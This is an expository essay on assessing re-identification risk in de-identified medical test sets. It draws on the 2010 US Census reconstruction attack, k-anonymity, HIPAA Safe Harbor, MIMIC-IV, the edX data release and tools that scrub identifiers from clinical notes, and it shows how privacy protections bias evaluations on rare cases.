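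Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the Census Bureau, argue in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that an attacker who is exploiting a breach has no reason to report it, so the lack of known breaches, which defenders of current practice also cite, does not show that records are safe. Some data providers forbid their users to allege that they have identified anyone. Narayanan and Shmatikov would therefore make the data holder show that nobody can link the records to people. That seems reasonable for a hospital, which has the original records and can check.

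Another defence is that a released file usually covers only part of the population, so an attacker can never be sure that a match is right. Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye answered this in 2019 with a statistical model that uses an incomplete sample to estimate how common each combination of details is in the whole population. Across 210 sets of census and survey data, the model scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at distinguishing people who were unique in the population from those who were not, where guessing would score 0.5. They estimated that 15 demographic details would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Most test sets hold fewer demographic details than that, but they also include medical ones.

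### Estimating the risk in a test set

The hospital can start by listing, for each record, the details that an outsider could plausibly know, including medical ones, and counting how many patients share them. *PrivMeSA* (2026) does this for a medical AI system that sends parts of a patient's story to outside models. It compares the disclosed details with all 205,504 patients in the emergency-department part of MIMIC-IV, and treats a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer patients match. The limit comes from the US agency that runs Medicare, which withholds any count below 11. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a risk threshold of 0.09, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). The two limits are nearly the same, because a random pick from 11 people has a 9.1% chance of being right.

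The hospital should count all its patients who share a record's identifying details, not only those in the test set. Suppose the set contains one 47-year-old man from a certain district, and the hospital's full records contain 39 others. A neighbour who matches the record to one of these 40 men has a 1 in 40 chance of being right. The oversampled patients with the rare condition lack this protection, because anyone who is unique among them in the test set is also unique among them in the hospital's records.

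The count does not cover an attacker who doesn't know that the target was a patient at this hospital. For that attacker, the relevant group is everyone in the area, and the hospital has to estimate how likely a person is to be unique in it. If an area has n people and a share p of them have a certain combination of details, a person with that combination has a (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the only one. Rocher and colleagues use this formula, taking p from their model. For Sweeney's average ZIP code, where n is 25,000 and p is 1/56,940, the formula gives 64%, close to Golle's figure for the whole country.

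In a town of 50,000 people, a patient whose combination of age, sex and district occurs in one person in 10,000 shares it with about five others and has a 0.7% chance of being the only one. If the record also shows a diagnosis that one in 1,000 townspeople has, the full combination occurs in one person in ten million, and the chance of being the only one rises to 99.5%. This assumes that the condition is equally common at every age and in both sexes, which is seldom true. The hospital has only a handful of records from which to estimate how common a rare combination is, so the estimate is least reliable for the patients at greatest risk of being identified.

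A test attack can check these calculations. A team with legal and ethical approval tries to identify patients in the draft, working inside the hospital's own systems, and the hospital compares the answers with the true names. The team has to state what it assumes an outsider knows, because the results depend heavily on this. Charpentier and Lison's success rate on the biographies went from 6% to 80% as they changed that assumption. The hospital should also record wrong matches, since an attacker who names the wrong person can harm that person too.

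*Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes having the simulated attacker produce a shortlist of people for each document, which is more informative than a success rate. The list is long enough to include the true patient with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. If it contains only three names, the hospital can remove more detail or withhold the document. The guarantee holds only for the simulated attacker, so the hospital needs to repeat the exercise when better models appear.

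An average success rate can hide a much higher risk for some patients. Suppose the team correctly names 40 of the 2,000 people in the draft, or 2%, and 30 of those 40 are among the 200 patients with the rare condition. The rate is then 15% for patients with the condition, with an interval from 11% to 21%, and 0.6% for everyone else. The hospital should publish both rates. The 30 named patients are only 1.5% of the file, but they provide 15% of its evidence on the rare condition. Even if the team had named none of the 200, the rule of three would put the highest plausible rate for that group at about 1.5%.

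## The reconstruction of the 2010 Census and what it proved

The attacks described so far started from a file with one row per person. A hospital might try to prevent them by publishing only tables, such as the number of patients by age, sex and diagnosis. Census offices relied on this approach for decades. The US Census Bureau tested it by trying to reconstruct the individual records behind its own 2010 tables.

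The Bureau had protected the 2010 data in two steps. It first exchanged the locations of some households with those of similar households elsewhere (swapping), so that a published location might be wrong. It then counted the swapped records into tables for every census block, the smallest census area, which has about 50 residents on average and sometimes only one. The Bureau considered the swapped records themselves too revealing to publish in full, so it released only a 10% sample, with extra protections and no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. The tables, however, were built from all the swapped records and gave locations down to the block.

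### How counts turn back into records

Each published count is an equation about the people in a block, and with enough equations only one set of people fits. As an invented example, a block has four residents: a man aged 40 to 44, a woman aged 35 to 39, a woman aged 70 to 74 and a girl aged 9. One table gives these ages and sexes, and other tables count Asian and White residents. Let a, b, c and d stand for the man, the younger woman, the older woman and the girl, each equal to 1 if the person is Asian and 0 if White.

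1. The block has two Asian residents, so a + b + c + d = 2.
2. One Asian resident is an adult, so a + b + c = 1. Subtracting this from the first equation gives d = 1, and the girl is Asian.
3. Two Asian residents are female, so b + c + d = 2. Since d = 1, one of the two women is Asian, and the man is White.
4. No Asian resident is 65 or older, so c = 0 and b = 1.

After three counts, two solutions remained, because either woman could have been the Asian one. The fourth count left only one solution, so a neighbour who knows her age can now work out that the woman in her late thirties is Asian, although this appears in no table.

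The same method works on real blocks, but it takes more equations and a computer. In one 16-person block in Alabama, the tables show 12 Black and 4 White residents, and only one set of 16 records fits all the counts. The block has one man aged 67 to 69, and he must be recorded as non-Hispanic White. People who work with census data already knew this was possible. Jarmin and colleagues quote a state demographer who told a meeting that users could build such records from earlier censuses, and that it was "just a pain in the neck".

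### What 34 sets of tables gave away

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, all Bureau employees or contractors at the time, applied the method to the whole country. They used 34 of the 180 published table sets, or about 5 billion of 150 billion statistics, to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (whether the person is Hispanic). The *Harvard Data Science Review* accepted the final version in 2025.

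The block tables give age in 38 bands, which are single years up to 21 and wider after that. Two of the tables fix the number of males and females in every band, so the reconstruction is always exact for block, sex and age band and can be wrong only about race and ethnicity.

The team then calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. 70% of inhabited blocks had only one solution. These blocks are small, with about 22 residents each, and together hold 97 million people, or 31% of the population. Across the country, no alternative solution could differ on more than 20.1% of the records. The calculation uses only public tables, so an attacker can also find out which blocks have only one solution.

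When the team left out two tables on race, the number of people in blocks where only one set of records fit the tables fell from 97 million to 83 million. Tables that look harmless separately may therefore reveal patients' records when combined. Before a hospital publishes tables on its 200 patients with the rare condition, such as age by sex, sex by district and district by month, it should try to reconstruct the records from all of them together.

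"One solution" means that the reconstructed records match the swapped file, which differs from people's real answers. Abowd and colleagues compared the reconstruction with the real answers and found that 91.9% of records matched on all five details with age in bands, and 46.6% with exact age. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the rate with age in bands was lower, at 74.0%, because the Bureau had swapped more households there.

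### Whether the attack does better than guessing

Reconstructed records have no names, so the team linked them by block, sex and age to two sources that do. The first was a file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates from four commercial data companies. Its quality was poor, as only 37.1% of its usable records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band. The second was an extract from the census itself, used to simulate an attacker with an excellent address list. In both cases, the attacker infers the race and ethnicity that the named person gave to the census. The team measured precision, the share of these inferences that are right.

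The Bureau first reported results in 2019, without comparing them with what an attacker could have guessed. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota likened this to a clinical trial with no control group. They simulated 10,000 blocks with random residents, made random guesses about them, and matched 41% of records on all five details, compared with about 45% for the Bureau's reconstruction.

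Ruggles and Van Riper were right to ask for a control, but their simulation was a poor one. According to Jarmin and colleagues, it counted a guess as correct if anyone in the block had that age and sex, even if earlier guesses had already matched the same person. An attacker who always guessed "50-year-old woman" would score about 57% this way, though such women were less than 1% of the population. Ruggles has also argued that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. It is reasonable to describe the exact ages as mostly wrong, but not the age bands.

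*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) makes a stronger objection, based on guessing that each person had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. The guess requires only an address, and it was right 75% of the time for 98% of people. The Bureau's attack, which also used age and sex, reached the same precision for 85%. For 11% of people the guess was virtually certain, because everyone in their block had the same race and ethnicity. Francis used 2010 data that the Bureau had reprocessed with the noise system it was preparing for 2020. He argued that if such a guess violates privacy, the new system does not prevent it, and if it doesn't, the Bureau had measured the wrong thing. He favoured the second reading, since the Bureau publishes block tables so that people can draw this kind of conclusion.

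The final paper by Abowd and colleagues includes the missing control, and its national figures support Francis. With the commercial data, the attack's precision was 41.2%, compared with 45.9% for always guessing the most common group. A perfect copy of the swapped file would have scored 48.5%. The attack did worse than guessing partly because the team took whichever solution the software found first. In a block with several solutions, this could exchange the races of two neighbours and get both wrong, while the simple guess would usually get one of them right.

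### What an attacker could infer if the record were absent

Whether these figures show a breach depends on what counts as revealing something about a person. Abowd and colleagues use a test that also underlies differential privacy. They ask whether an attacker could have made the same inference if the Bureau had published the same tables without that person's record. If not, the inference came from the person's own answers and the Bureau has failed to protect them; otherwise, the attacker has learned about the community.

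In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as White in 2020. Anyone who guesses that a resident is White will be right 96.7% of the time, whether or not that resident returned a census form. Similarly, as Jarmin and colleagues point out, an insurer can use a study linking smoking to cancer to infer something about every smoker, including those who never took part.

The paper illustrates the test with a block of ten people, nine of them White and one Asian, none Hispanic. If a White resident's record is left out, the tables show eight White people and one Asian person, and guessing that the missing person belongs to the most common group is correct. If the Asian resident's record is left out, the tables show nine White people, and the same method gives the wrong answer. With the Asian resident's record included, the tables contain one Asian person of a certain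 sex and age band. If nobody else in the block has that sex and age band, an attacker who knows these two details can infer that the resident is Asian. Guessing the most common group is right for nine of the ten residents and the attack is right for all ten, so their accuracy seems close, but the Asian resident accounts for the entire difference.

Running this test in full is impractical because it would mean deleting each American in turn and redoing the tables, the swapping and the attack. The team instead looked at the people most likely to fail it, about 3.4 million in the census. Each differs from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, is the only person there of their sex and age band, and lives in a block with only one possible reconstruction.

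| People and attacker's data | Attack's precision | Guessing the commonest group | Guessing in proportion to the block's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed people, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed people, accurate data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The paper's summary reports 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people, which slightly overstates the result. Even with accurate data, the attack found a matching record for only 2.4 million of them, and about 2.3 million of those matches were correct. Swapping had probably moved the other 1 million people to different blocks, which protected more than a quarter of the group. But an attacker who found a match would be right about 95% of the time.

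The problem extends beyond this group. Among 23.8 million people who differed from the most common group and lived in blocks of fewer than 100 residents, the attack was right more than half the time. Its precision was at least 32.6 percentage points higher than that of proportional guessing.

An average over the whole population could not have shown this. Even if the attack had been wrong about all 2.3 million, its precision with accurate data would have fallen only from 77.9% to 77.0%. The hospital's overall accuracy score hides its 20 rare cases in the same way. In the census, the protection was meant for the people hidden by the average. Judging a protected test set by its average risk and average score can therefore miss both kinds of harm to the same patients.

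The test removes one record at a time, so it can pass a release that exposes several similar people together, which matters for medical data. Jarmin and colleagues describe a hypothetical table showing that all ten 43-year-old men of one ethnicity in a postcode have cancer, which they regard as a breach. Removing one man would still leave nine who all have cancer, and an attacker would draw the same conclusion about him. A family with an inherited disease could be exposed in the same way, so a hospital should also try removing whole families or clusters.

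### Many solutions, and reconstructions that rank their own records

Muralidhar objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) that many different reconstructions fit the same tables. He took as an example the 13 non-Hispanic Black men aged 25 to 29 in one Wyoming tract of 8,164 people. The tract tables show that one is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29, but not which block each man lives in, so there are 308,880 ways to assign the ages. He then built ten reconstructions for all 338 men in that age band and linked each reconstruction to an invented file of names. On average, two reconstructions gave the same name to only 16% of the records. Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer repeated the argument in 2023.

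The objection is correct for exact ages, but all 308,880 solutions agree on every man's block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. If he is the only man in his block aged 25 to 29, an attacker doesn't need to know his exact age. Jarmin and colleagues add that Muralidhar overlooked tables with finer detail on age and race, and that his example block had 450 people, about nine times the average. The calculation showing that 70% of blocks have only one solution directly rebuts his objection, though the Bureau had published little of it when he wrote.

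Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023) used the many solutions in a different attack, described in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*. They produced many approximate reconstructions of the same area and ranked each type of record by how often it appeared. When they tested this on artificial records that the Bureau had published to resemble the 2010 Census, nearly all of the highest-ranked types were in the data. They acknowledge that the method recovers only some of the records, and that an attacker without the true data would not know how far down the ranking to trust.

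Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, repeated the experiment on 50 tracts and 300 blocks. They found that the highest-ranked records were the most common ones, which many people share, and that the records of unique people did not appear near the top. The method also generated about 4 to 48 times as many nonexistent record types as there were real types in the data.

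Dick and colleagues replied that people are not protected by having identical records. If two 46-year-old married men have the same race, education, income and citizenship, an attacker who learns that record learns both men's incomes. Sánchez and colleagues answered that this works only if no other man with the same public details has a different income, and if the false records don't suggest other incomes. Their objection seems sound for this attack, which is weakest on the unusual people that a test set of rare cases would contain. It does not apply to the Bureau's attack in blocks with one solution, where there are no false records and unusual people are the easiest to find.

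### What remains in dispute

The reconstruction is now hard to deny because the team published the programs and public data needed to repeat it. Outsiders cannot repeat the step that adds names and checks them, because it uses confidential answers, but the journal's editor and reviewers could.

The 95.4% result for the commercial data is weaker than it looks because it covers only people whom the commercial file placed in the right block, and an attacker in 2010 could not have known which people those were. A landlord, employer or government agency with good addresses would not have this problem, so the 95.2% for accurate data is the better guide to the risk. That figure is also an estimate of what could happen, as the Bureau has not shown that anyone outside it has carried out such an attack.

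Critics also doubt that learning someone's race does much harm. Abowd and colleagues say they chose race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and that an attacker could extend the method to identify same-sex marriages, adopted children or tenants who exceed their lease's occupancy limit. This is plausible because the Bureau also published household tables, but the team did not attempt it. In any case, US law protects all census answers, whether or not they are sensitive.

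Researchers also disagree about what counts as privacy loss. Christopher Kenny and colleagues, who studied how the new protections affected voting districts, argued that it should be defined as the change that publication makes in an attacker's beliefs. Jarmin and colleagues object that this would count the smoking study as a breach and forbid many of the findings that statistics exist to produce. Their own test distinguishes breaches from such findings well, but it requires people to imagine a census that never took place.

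### How the alternatives compared

The Bureau replaced its 2010 method with a noise system based on differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues checked this choice by applying the new system, and two versions of swapping, to the original 2010 answers and running the same attack on each. The figures below for the most exposed people assume an attacker with accurate data.

| Protection | Most exposed people matched | Race and ethnicity right | Precision | All reconstructed records that matched real answers (age in bands) |
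|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 method | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95.2% | 91.9% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97.4% | 91.1% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 2020 noise system | 671,000 | 147,000 | 21.8% | 36.6% |

Noise reduced the attacker's precision to about 20.2%, the level expected from guessing in proportion to the block's groups. Swapping half of all homes still left the attacker right about three times in four, and it made the published statistics far less accurate than noise did on most of the Bureau's measures. Swapping 5% of homes kept the statistics about as accurate as in 2010 but protected the exposed people less than the 2010 method had.

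The comparison is somewhat unfair to swapping. In 2010 the Bureau concentrated its swaps on unusual households in small blocks, but the experimental swaps did not target small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 94.9% of the records reconstructed after the 5% swap matched real answers, compared with 74.0% for the 2010 method. A better-targeted swap at a high rate might have protected the people at risk with less loss of accuracy, but the team did not report one. Jarmin and colleagues doubt that targeting would be enough. In the 2010 Census, 57% of people were the only person in their block with their combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity, so a swap aimed at everyone unusual would have to move most of the population.

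The team tested suppression by applying rules adapted from the 1980 Census to the four tables that states use to draw voting districts. The rules would have blanked up to 83.8% of the cells and withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level tables. Readers could still have worked out some of the blanked counts by subtraction. If a table shows a total of 20 and one blank cell beside a count of 17, the blank must be 3. To prevent this, the Bureau would have had to blank further cells, which the 1980 rules did not require. States need block counts to give districts equal populations, so the team concluded that suppression would make the tables useless for this purpose.

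Abowd and colleagues did not test coarsening, the method the Commerce Department preferred in its 2026 order. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd says coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting 2030 data unusable. Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist when it chose noise, so he has a stake in the argument. But the reconstruction succeeded because the 2010 tables combined small areas with fine detail, and if the Bureau cannot add noise or swap records, it will have to give up much of its small-area data or much of its detail.

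## Removing and grouping details, and what that does to rare cases

Unlike the Census Bureau, which had tables to protect, the hospital wants to release 2,000 individual records. Traditionally, it would delete direct identifiers such as names, coarsen the quasi-identifiers, and then suppress any record that still stands out. US statistical agencies now also depend mainly on coarsening and suppression, because of the Commerce Department's 2026 order. Suppression removes the unusual records, so it harms tests of rare cases the most.

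### Making each record look like several others

The hospital needs a rule for when to stop coarsening. The best-known one is k-anonymity, which Sweeney described in 2002. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it belongs to at least k people. With k = 3, an attacker who knows a patient's age, sex and postcode finds at least three matching records and can't tell which one is the patient's.

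Here are eight invented patients. The hospital has deleted their names, treats age, sex and postcode as the quasi-identifiers, and wants k = 3.

| Patient | Original details | Diagnosis | Ten-year age bands | Two age bands, no sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71, woman, 4410 | Rare condition | 70–79, woman, 44xx | 50 or over, 44xx |
| 2 | 74, woman, 4420 | Pneumonia | 70–79, woman, 44xx | 50 or over, 44xx |
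| 3 | 78, woman, 4410 | Broken hip | 70–79, woman, 44xx | 50 or over, 44xx |
| 4 | 42, man, 4410 | Appendicitis | 40–49, man, 44xx | Under 50, 44xx |
| 5 | 45, man, 4420 | Asthma | 40–49, man, 44xx | Under 50, 44xx |
| 6 | 47, man, 4420 | Broken wrist | 40–49, man, 44xx | Under 50, 44xx |
| 7 | 49, man, 4410 | Kidney stone | 40–49, man, 44xx | Under 50, 44xx |
| 8 | 19, woman, 4410 | Rare condition | Withheld | Under 50, 44xx |

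Every original record is unique. After the hospital groups ages into ten-year bands and shortens postcodes, the records of the three women in their seventies look the same, as do those of the four men in their forties. Patient 8's record is still unique, so the hospital withholds it. If the condition mostly affects old people, withholding her record removes the difficult case from the file and leaves the typical ones.

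The hospital could keep all eight records, including patient 8's, by using only two age bands and dropping sex. Her case was difficult because she was 19, but the system under test would then receive her age only as under 50.

Cautious experts can remove more records than necessary. The HHS Office for Civil Rights describes an expert who finds only one 25-year-old man from a certain region in a dataset. Five such men live there, but the expert has no way to know this and so recommends deleting the record.

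The count also depends on which details the hospital treats as quasi-identifiers. A colleague who has heard about patient 1's illness can use the diagnosis to find her. If the hospital treated diagnosis as a quasi-identifier too, it would have to withhold all eight records, because no diagnosis occurs three times. It would also have to withhold most of the 200 rare cases in its draft, because two sexes, nine age bands and ten districts make 180 combinations, or about one patient for each.

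A k-anonymous file can still reveal a diagnosis if everyone in a group shares it, as in a hypothetical table of ten men who all had cancer. If a file included only three women in their seventies and all three had a rare condition, a neighbour who knew they were in the file would learn this about each of them. Oversampling people with the condition makes such groups more likely.

For health data, the Office for Civil Rights sets no universal value of k and leaves the expert to choose one that suits the likely recipients. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains that this choice is hard because, although k is easy to understand, there is no straightforward way to work out how much a larger k reduces the risk of a privacy incident. The effect on a test set is easier to work out, because the hospital can count the rare cases it would lose at each value of k.

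### What Safe Harbor hides

A US hospital that uses Safe Harbor follows a list of 18 kinds of identifier and doesn't have to count how many patients share each combination of details. Besides names and identifying numbers, it must remove every date more precise than a year that relates directly to the patient, including birth, admission, discharge and death. It must merge all ages over 89 into one category. It must also remove any place smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code. If the area those digits cover has 20,000 people or fewer, it must replace them with 000.

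These changes greatly reduce the risk of identifying people from demographic details. Date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out most US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%, according to an estimate cited by the Office for Civil Rights. But a file that gives only years can't show that a patient's kidneys failed over two days. The file also gives no location for patients from thinly populated areas, so an evaluator can't check whether a system does worse in one remote district.

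Safe Harbor's list of details to remove doesn't include diagnoses, and the rule doesn't require a hospital to delete whole records. Rare cases therefore stay in the file, but some of those patients can still be identified, as the matches to news stories in Maine and Vermont showed. A hospital does not meet the standard if it actually knows that someone could use the remaining details to identify a patient. A hospital that had named 30 patients with the rare condition in a test attack would probably know this.

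Expert Determination is more flexible. The Office for Civil Rights gives the example of an expert who prepares two versions of a dataset, one with detailed locations and coarse ages and the other with exact ages and coarse locations. A hospital could use these to test two different claims, as long as nobody could join the versions. This would be harder to do safely for a rare condition, because a diagnosis and a few laboratory results could be enough to match the two copies of a record.

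### Dates and ages in MIMIC-IV

MIMIC-IV keeps more information about time than a file with only years would. Its date shift preserves intervals, and it also preserves clock times because it is always a whole number of days. According to the MIMIC documentation, the previous version, MIMIC-III, also kept the day of the week and the season. MIMIC-IV drops both and provides the approximate year instead.

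The change addressed a problem that Naumann, Hughes and colleagues (2019) pointed out. Benchmarks built on MIMIC-III assigned records to training or testing without regard to when the care took place, so evaluators could not tell whether a model would keep working as medical practice changed.

| Question about a system | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do worse at night? | Yes | Yes |
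| Does it do worse at weekends? | Yes | No |
| Does it do worse in winter? | Yes | No |
| Does it do worse as practice changes over the years? | No | Roughly |
| Does it notice an outbreak? | No | No |

"Yes" means that the dates let an evaluator ask the question. "Roughly" means that MIMIC-IV places each patient in a three-year period, such as 2008–2010. In the MIMIC documentation's example, a patient's false year 2153 stands for some year in that period, so an admission in 2155 took place between 2010 and 2012. The 2020–2022 period covers both January 2020 and the first wave of COVID-19 that spring, so an evaluator can't use the dates to compare patients from before and during that wave.

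MIMIC-IV gives everyone over 89 the age 91, so a system that uses age to recommend a dose or predict survival will treat a 101-year-old as ten years younger. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, released 1,381 real notes from Stanford for testing de-identification software and capped ages at 89, which makes the same patient indistinguishable from someone who is 89. Both datasets therefore give wrong or vague ages for the very old, a small group whose age matters medically.

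The MIMIC-IV team removed any date of death more than a year after a patient's last discharge. An empty field therefore means that no death was recorded within that year, and nobody can use the data to test predictions of five-year survival.

### How withheld records change a score

Suppose the hospital judges 8 of its 20 rare cases too distinctive and withholds them. The table compares systems A and B from the earlier example on the records the hospital keeps and those it withholds.

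| Rare cases | System A detects | System B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 12 kept | 11 (92%) | 10 (83%) |
| 8 withheld | 4 (50%) | 7 (88%) |
| All 20 | 15 (75%) | 17 (85%) |

On the protected test set, A appears to detect 92% of these patients, but its true detection rate is 75%. A also ranks ahead of B on the protected set, although B is ahead on the full set.

The size of the error follows from a simple formula. Let d be the share of cases withheld, K the score on the cases kept, and D the score on the cases withheld. The true score is (1 − d)K + dD, and the protected set reports K. Subtracting one from the other gives:

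bias = d × (K − D)

For system A, the bias is 0.4 × (0.917 − 0.5), or about 17 points. For system B, it is 0.4 × (0.833 − 0.875), or about −2 points. If the withheld cases were as hard as the rest, the bias would be zero and the hospital would lose only precision.

Overall accuracy gives no warning, because system A scores 95.0% both with and without the eight withheld records.

The confidence interval gives little warning either. Wilson's interval for 11 detections in 12 cases runs from 65% to 99%, which includes the true 75% but is so wide that the test shows little. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the protected set would have 110 detections in 120 cases. The interval would then run from 85% to 95%, so the larger test would look more convincing while excluding the true rate.

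Only someone with the withheld records can calculate D. The hospital can calculate it for systems A and B, but the results won't apply to the next system, as the difference between A and B shows. The hospital can at least publish how many rare cases it withheld. An outsider who knows that 8 of 20 are missing can work out that A detects between 11 and 19 of the 20, or 55% to 95%.

### The edX courses

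The same bias has appeared in real data. In 2014, a team from MIT and Harvard took records of 841,687 course registrations on edX, the universities' platform for free online courses, and released a de-identified subset, which Daries and colleagues (2014) describe in *Privacy, Anonymity, and Big Data in the Social Sciences*. Each row covered one person in one of 16 courses. The team chose k = 5, following US Department of Education advice that many statisticians treat 3 as the minimum and that 5 to 10 is safer. The quasi-identifiers were country, gender, age, education, the course, and the number of forum posts, which anyone could count on the public forums.

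Daries and colleagues compared two ways of reaching k = 5. One relied mostly on suppression. The other first grouped birth years into pairs and higher post counts into groups of five, so that fewer records had to be suppressed.

| | Original | More coarsening | More suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations withheld | – | 18% | 24% |
| Registrations that earned a certificate | 5.1% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
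| Women | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| People with at least a bachelor's degree | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Median recorded actions, most engaged students | 3,645 | 2,194 | 2,052 |

The share of students with a degree did not change, but the certificate rate, which was central to the debate about whether such courses worked, fell by almost half. Only 8% of students had posted in a forum, which made their records more distinctive. They also tended to be active in other ways, so the process removed many of the most committed students.

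Withholding 24% of registrations lowered the certificate rate from 5.1% to 2.8%. By the bias formula, about 12.5% of the withheld registrations must have earned a certificate, more than four times the rate among those that remained. Smaller courses also lost a larger share of their registrations. The course with 181,410 registrations, for which the team had no forum data, lost 4% to 6%, and one with 12,243 lost 44% to 54%.

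Coarsening can also weaken relationships in the data. The correlation between a student's grade and number of forum posts was 0.146 in the original data and 0.156 after the process that favoured suppression, but 0.064 in the version with more coarsening, because grouping the post counts hid differences between them.

A later analysis of the same data, *How to De-Identify Your Data*, confirmed that the averages shift most when rare quasi-identifier values go together with high grades or activity. It also found that widening the groups until each held at least 5,000 records was a better compromise. The researchers then needed to suppress far fewer records, and the shares of students at each level of participation differed from the originals by less than three percentage points, in most cases less than one. The original method had distorted some results by as much as 20%.

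That is a real improvement for common outcomes, but less so for rare ones. An error of just under three points is larger than the 2.3-point drop in the certificate rate, and it could hide most of a 5% outcome. Groups of equal size also have to cover the widest range of values where there are the fewest people, so the most unusual students lose the most detail.

A researcher later used LinkedIn to identify three students in the edX file, and thousands more may have been vulnerable.

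### Scrubbing clinical notes

A table has a column for postcode, but in a doctor's note an identifier can appear anywhere. Hospitals use scrubbing software to find identifiers in the text and remove or replace them. The software can miss an identifier, which harms privacy, or remove ordinary text, which harms fidelity. Its recall is the share of identifiers it finds, and its precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers. Rewriting the whole note under differential privacy is an alternative to scrubbing.

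Higher recall usually comes with lower precision. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested several combinations of tools on nursing notes from intensive care. One found 98.9% of the identifiers, but only about 54% of the passages it removed were identifiers. Another found 96.5% of the identifiers, and 83.2% of the passages it removed were identifiers.

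De-identification software sometimes removes clinically relevant text that identifies no one. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) filled 2,000 MIMIC-III discharge summaries and 204 referral letters from Alberta with invented identifiers, then ran several de-identification tools on them, including the language model Llama 3.3. For three tools on each collection, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 wrong removals per tool. Of each 500, 14 to 89 changed clinically relevant information in the Alberta letters, and 252 to 444 did in the MIMIC-III summaries. Physicians rated most of these changes as serious. If the sample was representative, Llama 3.3 wrongly removed about 13 clinically relevant words or parts of words from each MIMIC-III summary.

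The effect on rare cases could easily be worse than this average. Many rare diseases, such as Fabry disease, are named after a person, and a tool that mistakes the name for a patient's would delete the diagnosis. The main results from Aghakasiri and colleagues do not separate rare conditions from common ones, so they don't show whether rare cases fare worse.

#### Identifiers that software and people both miss

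Researchers measure recall against notes in which people have marked the identifiers, though people miss some too. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of them, compared with 76% and 80% for two purpose-built tools.

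The models also removed 414 terms that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them, from the ten notes with the most disagreements, and confirmed that all 49 were real identifiers. Most were local terms, such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building. When the team checked the ten notes again for the terms it had found, it added 227 identifiers to the 1,531 already marked. The annotators probably missed a smaller share in the other notes, which had fewer disagreements. Even so, a building name, a rare diagnosis and a date could together identify a child with cancer.

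Some of the removals that lower a tool's precision are therefore correct, and a note that passes the check may still contain identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 local identifiers that the annotators marked. When Palacios and colleagues named these types of identifier in the instructions, it found 48 of the 61 but removed more clinical text. Adding examples of text to leave alone recovered some of the lost precision. A hospital would need to write such instructions for its own abbreviations and buildings.

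Tools trained on one set of notes can also miss many names in another. Burkin cites an earlier result where a model trained on one collection of records found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while tools that looked names up in dictionaries found 97%. Posada and colleagues' model found 79% of hospital names in the Stanford notes but 39% in an older collection from elsewhere. A hospital can't rely on a tool's published recall until it has tested the tool on its own notes.

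#### Blanks and invented replacements

The notes that accompany MIMIC-IV replace each identifier with three underscores, which don't show what kind of identifier it was. Burkin wrote rules to guess the kind from context, but 41% of the blanks in one half of the notes matched none of the rules. In a sample of 100 of these unmatched blanks, read in context, all had replaced names. A system tested on the notes also has to work out what kind of identifier is missing when it reads that a patient came from "\_\_\_" and saw "\_\_\_".

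Posada and colleagues replaced each identifier with a realistic false one and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90. The notes read naturally, and the intervals between dates stay correct. Tools that replace each identifier separately do worse because they can introduce contradictions. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the software turned one doctor into two people. It also changed a patient's birth year to 1980 and left the visit in 2023, so the patient is 43 but recalls pain that began around their 50th birthday.

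Das and colleagues at Oracle scored existing methods at 46% for keeping timelines coherent and 62% for keeping people and places consistent. Their own method, which tracks each person and date across a patient's whole record, scored about 92% on both. Contradictions in these details can make a test case harder than the real one or cause a system to be penalised for pointing them out.

#### Studies that found little loss

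Results on MIMIC-III discharge summaries are more reassuring. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 tools on these summaries, using a language model to judge what share of sentences kept their clinical meaning. The share was 98% or 99% for 13 of the tools, compared with averages in the mid-90s for the Alberta letters on the same measure.

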